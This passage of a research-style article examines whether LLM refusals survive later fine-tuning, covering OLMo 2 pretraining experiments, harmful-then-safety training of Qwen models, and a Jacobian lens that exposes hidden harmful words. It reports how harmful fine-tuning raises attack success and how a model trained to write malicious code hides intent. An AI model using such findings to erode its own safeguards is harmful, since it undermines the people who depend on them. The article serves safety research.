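Most of the other texts gave little or no protection. The documents about AI behavior had no consistent effect, although they contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the safety version probably learned more than refusal phrases. The results for the synthetic educational text are harder to explain because it barely helped on AdvBench, but after DPO that version's overall refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety version's.

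The order of the training texts affected how much refusal DPO removed. The team trained two more versions on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first. After another 500 million tokens of web text, the safety text no longer gave any visible protection.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Sam and colleagues that introducing safety data early in pretraining can make refusals more robust. But they kept including safety data until the end of pretraining, so none of their models finished on web text alone. Both results are compatible with the idea that the data at the end of pretraining strongly influences how a model responds to later training.

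The effect faded when the last 500 million tokens made up a smaller share of pretraining. With a checkpoint already trained on 504 billion tokens, the safety text reduced erosion by only 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across runs. At 4 trillion tokens, the reduction was about 0.5 points. At the original checkpoint, cutting the safety text to 5 million tokens also nearly eliminated the effect, while 50 million tokens still produced a clear effect.

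Lu and colleagues conclude that the share of pretraining is what matters. The share explains both comparisons, though each has another possible explanation, since the later checkpoints were better trained and the smaller windows contained less safety text. Olmo 3's midtraining amounts to about 1.7% of its main pretraining stage. A stage of that size might be large enough to matter, but we can't tell from a 1-billion-parameter model.

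The 4-trillion-token checkpoint also fits poorly with the elasticity theory, which predicts that more pretraining makes alignment easier to undo. Its web version still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, so it lost at most 15 points, less than half the loss at 49 billion tokens. The better-trained model may have initially learned to refuse more thoroughly.

### What the surviving refusals are worth

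The team counted refusals by searching the start of each answer for ten phrases. This crude method seems to have worked well here, since WildGuard, a classifier trained to judge the meaning of an answer, agreed with it on 97% to 99% of answers and gave nearly the same difference between the two versions.

The surviving refusals may not have made the model safer. On safe or borderline requests that resemble harmful ones, the safety version's refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web version's. On toxic requests from the same benchmark, it fell 11.3 points less. So the safety text preserved a general tendency to refuse, including refusals a developer would want to remove. The harmfulness of the answers, as scored by WildGuard, differed at most weakly between the versions. However, the Pythia versions refused safe or borderline requests equally often after DPO, so the loss of helpfulness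 may be avoidable.

The researchers did not find out why the safety text helped. The refusal direction did not cleanly separate the two versions, and tests of flattery and personality traits showed no consistent differences. The persona account would suggest that the safety text strengthened a scrupulous character, in which case some of those traits should probably have changed too. However, a model this small may not have a stable character to measure.

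Most of these figures come from three runs that repeated SFT and DPO but not the extra pretraining, so some of the difference could come from chance in that pretraining. This is less of a concern because a separate safety version, trained on each document once instead of about 2.3 times, showed a similarly small drop in refusal on XSTest and AdvBench.

### How an early difference can stay hidden

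The same thing happens with abilities unrelated to safety. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text, then on a specialty such as music, and then on another subject such as chemistry. Some of the models had already seen part of the music data during pretraining. Right after the music training, models with and without this early exposure predicted music text almost equally well, but those with it lost less of that ability during the chemistry training.

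Their explanation uses a simplified network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Suppose a feature is useful only for music, where it has strength β. If the pretraining data is all ordinary web text, the feature has no strength and never forms. If music makes up a fraction α of the data, the feature has strength αβ, and it forms if that exceeds a threshold. With invented numbers, a β of 50 and a music share of 1% give a strength of 0.5, which exceeds a threshold of 0.3. Later music training can build on this feature, and the chemistry training that follows leaves it alone because chemistry text doesn't use it. If the feature never formed, the music training has to alter features that chemistry also uses, and the chemistry training overwrites those changes.

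If refusal works the same way, post-training could elicit a prepared feature in one model and repurpose shared features in another, and both would refuse equally often until somebody trained them further. But the theory doesn't explain the effect of order in OLMo 2. Training on safety text first should have created features that later training on ordinary web text mostly didn't change, but the protection disappeared. Real networks are more complicated than the simplified one, and web text contains plenty of material about harm, so training on it may well change such features.

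*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) likewise reports that a trained behavior survives later harmless SFT better after midtraining than after alignment SFT alone. Safety doesn't always erode much, though. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that kept most of their safety gains through later helpfulness training. The measure was the share of the gain that remained, relative to a model with only helpfulness training:

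$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Here S is a model's safety score. A persistence of 1 means helpfulness training undid none of the gain, and 0 means it undid all of it. Refusal erosion can't measure how much of the gain was undone, because it includes no comparison with a model that never had the safety training.

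### Harmful training before safety training

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of each of three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One copy went straight into safety training on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. The other was first trained to give harmful answers to those requests, then went through the same safety training. The team repeated the procedure three times at each size.

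Afterward, both copies gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% of 320 HarmBench requests on average. The researchers then trained both on harmful answers and compared how much attack success rose in each:

$$H(q)=[A_{\text{exposed}}(q)-A_{\text{exposed}}(0)]-[A_{\text{direct}}(q)-A_{\text{direct}}(0)]$$

Here A is the attack success rate after q harmful examples. "Exposed" is the copy with earlier harmful training, and "direct" is the copy without it. For the 4B model after 200 examples, this gives (44.8 − 0.0) − (32.9 − 0.2), or 12.1 percentage points.

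| Model | Direct, after 200 examples | Exposed, after 200 | Direct, after 1,000 | Exposed, after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 18.5% | 25.4% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4B | 32.9% | 44.8% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7B | 43.3% | 47.3% | 45.8% | 51.5% |

The exposed copies lost their safety faster at first, but the difference in the 4B model had disappeared by 800 examples. In the 7B model, the early difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The copies' earlier training also mattered less than the new training, since 200 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from almost none to about a third even in the direct 4B copy.

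The later harmful training used the same 1,000 requests and answers as the earlier round, so the exposed copies were relearning material they had already seen. They had also had one more stage of training than the direct copies. No copy was trained on harmless text during that extra stage, so the experiment can't show that the harmful content caused the difference. The OLMo 2 study is stronger in this respect because its web version had as much extra pretraining as its safety version.

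### Reading words behind a refusal

Yang and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the models before any further training. They used the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text:

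$$\text{lens}(h)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(Jh)\big)$$

Here h denotes the activations at one layer. J is the average effect of small changes in h on the final layer, estimated from many ordinary texts. The norm step rescales the result, W scores every token, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens can include words that never appear in the answer.

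The team applied the lens at four points in each answer to 800 harmful requests and kept the 20 highest-ranked words at each point. Another language model judged whether each word named something concretely harmful and relevant to the request. It then separated words for harmful goals and methods from words about recognizing or preventing harm. The main measure was the number of harmful goals and methods per list of 20 words.

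Averaged over eight kinds of harm, the exposed copies had about 0.07 more such words per list in the 0.5B and 7B models and 0.11 more in the 4B model. That is one extra word in every nine to fifteen lists. In the 7B model, the exposed copies had fewer such words for cyberattacks and hate.

The size of the gap also depended heavily on the method. In one run at each size, a simpler lens that skips J showed no gap in the 0.5B model and less than half the original gap in the 4B and 7B models. Using the same J for both copies more than doubled the gap in the 4B and 7B models.

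People checked 700 of the judge's decisions about relevance. They confirmed 107 of the 110 words that the judge had labeled as explicit hazards, so it rarely applied that label wrongly. This check did not cover the judge's harder decisions about whether a word named a harmful method or a recognized danger.

In one example, the exposed 4B copy refused a request while the lens showed the word "phishing". After 200 harmful examples, it complied with the same request and used that word. But the researchers chose their examples after seeing the later answers, and a model might also represent "phishing" because it has recognized a request it should refuse. The judge was given only the request and the word, so it couldn't tell whether the model was identifying a danger or was closer to helping. Better harm recognition in the exposed copies may therefore explain some of the gap.

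Gurnee and colleagues developed the lens mainly on large production models and don't know how well the structure it reveals carries over to small ones. It also works best for concepts that a single token can name. But they found that it can reveal harmful training even when a model's answer looks ordinary. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of such answers. They still don't consider it sufficient for monitoring a model's alignment.

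An internal difference may also not matter in practice. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), most of the 20 pairs of neural networks with different histories came to behave alike on the same data. Their internal representations remained different through 50,000 further training updates, but linear probes could extract the relevant information about equally well from both networks in a pair.

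### What a refusal test leaves out

These experiments show that models can refuse equally often but differ in how well their refusals survive further training. Neither team compared its matched models on disguised requests, so the experiments don't show that the models differ in safety without further training. Sam and colleagues tested their models with computer-optimized attacks. Under ordinary text generation, the timing of the safety data made no noticeable difference to these attacks, and its clearest effects appeared after fine-tuning on math. A hidden difference may therefore matter little in a finished model whose developer controls all further training. It matters much more in an open model, or in a checkpoint that will still go through DPO or reinforcement learning.

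The most direct test is to train a copy of the model further on harmless data and measure how much refusal it loses. The safety version of OLMo 2 lost between 6 and 24 points depending on the training chosen, but always less than the web version. Such a test may therefore be better at ranking candidates than at predicting how much refusal a customer's fine-tuning will remove. It should also measure refusals of harmless requests and the harmfulness of the answers, because the OLMo 2 versions differed much more in how often they refused than in how harmful their answers were.

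Internal measurements can't yet replace this test. The refusal direction did not distinguish the OLMo 2 versions, and the gap in the Qwen models is visible only when a model is compared with a copy that was trained differently. Someone who downloads a single model has no such copy and usually doesn't know what data the model was last trained on. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers publish that information along with the model's test scores.
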